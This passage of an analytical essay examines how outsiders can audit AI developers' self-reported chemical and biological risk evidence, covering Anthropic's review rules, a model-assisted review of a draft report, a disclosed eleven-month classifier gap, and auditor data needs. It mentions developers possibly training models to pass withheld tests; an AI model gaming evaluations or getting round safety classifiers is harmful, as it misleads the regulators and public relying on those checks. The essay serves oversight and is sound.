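The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 also requires Anthropic to arrange a review, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger one, however much of the biological evidence the company had removed. This rule is poorly suited to chemical and biological risk, where public safety gives a developer good reasons to redact and readers are least able to check what is missing.

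Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They have 30 days to comment publicly, and they say whether the public redactions were reasonable.

According to The Next Web and Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. Mowshowitz wanted one at least next time. METR's review did not cover chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic treats in separate sections of its Risk Reports. The MCNAIR reviewers cite a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example of the access an assessor should have. Some outside assessment of the biological evidence therefore seems to have taken place, but not at the Trust's request.

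Anthropic also tried a much quicker kind of review, in which it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that the company had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. The exercise is useful for finding omissions because a model can search far more internal material than a visiting reviewer, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained the model, chose the question and decided what to publish.

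### Whether to believe self-reported evidence

Developers benefit from appearing safe, which reassures customers and regulators, and from appearing powerful, which attracts investment. A developer may therefore understate the share of help that gets past its safeguards and overstate the uplift from its model. These distortions affect different parts of the risk estimate, so they don't cancel out.

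Suppose unrestricted use of a model adds 4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and safeguards let through 30% of that help. The remaining uplift is 1.2 points. A company that reported 8 points and 15% would arrive at the same total, but a government relying on its report would think the safeguards let through half as much help as they really do.

Those who trust developers' disclosures usually argue that some are too damaging to be public relations. Anthropic, for example, publicly disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months on one channel, and it downgraded its earlier safety assessment. If a candid developer would disclose such a gap 80% of the time and a secretive one 10% of the time, disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of candour.

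The ratio falls if the secret would probably have come out anyway. About 50,000 contractors had used the affected platforms, and Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. A secretive company that feared a leak might disclose the gap 40% of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 2. The disclosure would then be weaker evidence of the company's character, but readers could be more confident that they would hear about a known problem. Protecting employees who speak up has the same effect.

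A candid report can still be incomplete, because a company can disclose only the failures it has found, and Anthropic itself thinks it may have others. Admitting embarrassing failures also does not make a report's favourable claims more accurate. Anthropic had no reason to withhold its finding of no clearly concerning misuse in the contractor traffic, and that finding depended on a search of unknown sensitivity. An auditor with limited time should start with claims like this one, which help the company and which outsiders cannot check.

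Anthropic said it hoped its disclosures would prompt others to look for similar gaps, but The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have looked and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never looked. Treating their silence as a sign of better safety rewards all three equally. SB 53 discourages outright lies by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require a company to disclose every failed safeguard.

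### What an auditor would need

To recompute an estimate, an auditor needs the inputs to each factor as well as the result:

| Part of the estimate | What the auditor needs | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of attempts | Confirmed cases with dates, duplicates merged, numbers of users, and results from planted test cases | Correcting the count for attempts that monitors missed |
| Share of help let through | A list of every channel, when classifiers ran on it, and their error rates by topic | Finding unprotected channels and weak subjects |
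| Chance of success | Raw test scores, transcripts, and the model without its safeguards | Repeating tests with more time and computing |
| Chance of use, and harm | The sources and expert opinions behind each range | Substituting other reasonable assumptions |
| Final rating | The calculation, and the range that each word stands for | Checking that the rating follows from the numbers |

Some of these inputs would be easy to supply. An auditor could find out with one question how many actors and attempts are assumed in the August range for novel weapons, then ask for the evidence behind those numbers.

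Public documents have fallen far short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, yet each included useful details that the others left out, so an outsider could not have carried out the same checks on all three. STREAM covers only benchmark reporting, so a report with a perfect score would still not show how often people attempt misuse or how much help gets past the safeguards.

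SecureBio has tested several models before release and has published its conditions for doing so. It asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what someone could do after getting past the protections. It keeps some test questions private and gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. SecureBio can make an audit public even when much of the evidence must stay private, because it withholds hazardous details and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

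It is harder to keep payment from influencing assessors. SecureBio sometimes accepts payment from companies to cover its costs. It discloses these payments and never lets them depend on the result. An assessor that hopes for more work may still hesitate to publish a harsh judgement. That pressure would be weaker if a common fund paid assessors and someone other than the developer chose who reviews which model.

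Even a full audit of one developer could not show whether its suspicious users are the same people a rival has found. An auditor working for several developers could compare their account indicators, and one with a security clearance could also compare them with intelligence about particular institutions. Such an auditor would hold private research plans from many scientists who had done nothing wrong. Comparing only accounts that staff at one or more companies had already read and judged suspicious would exclude most of those scientists, but it would also miss projects that look harmless to each company separately.
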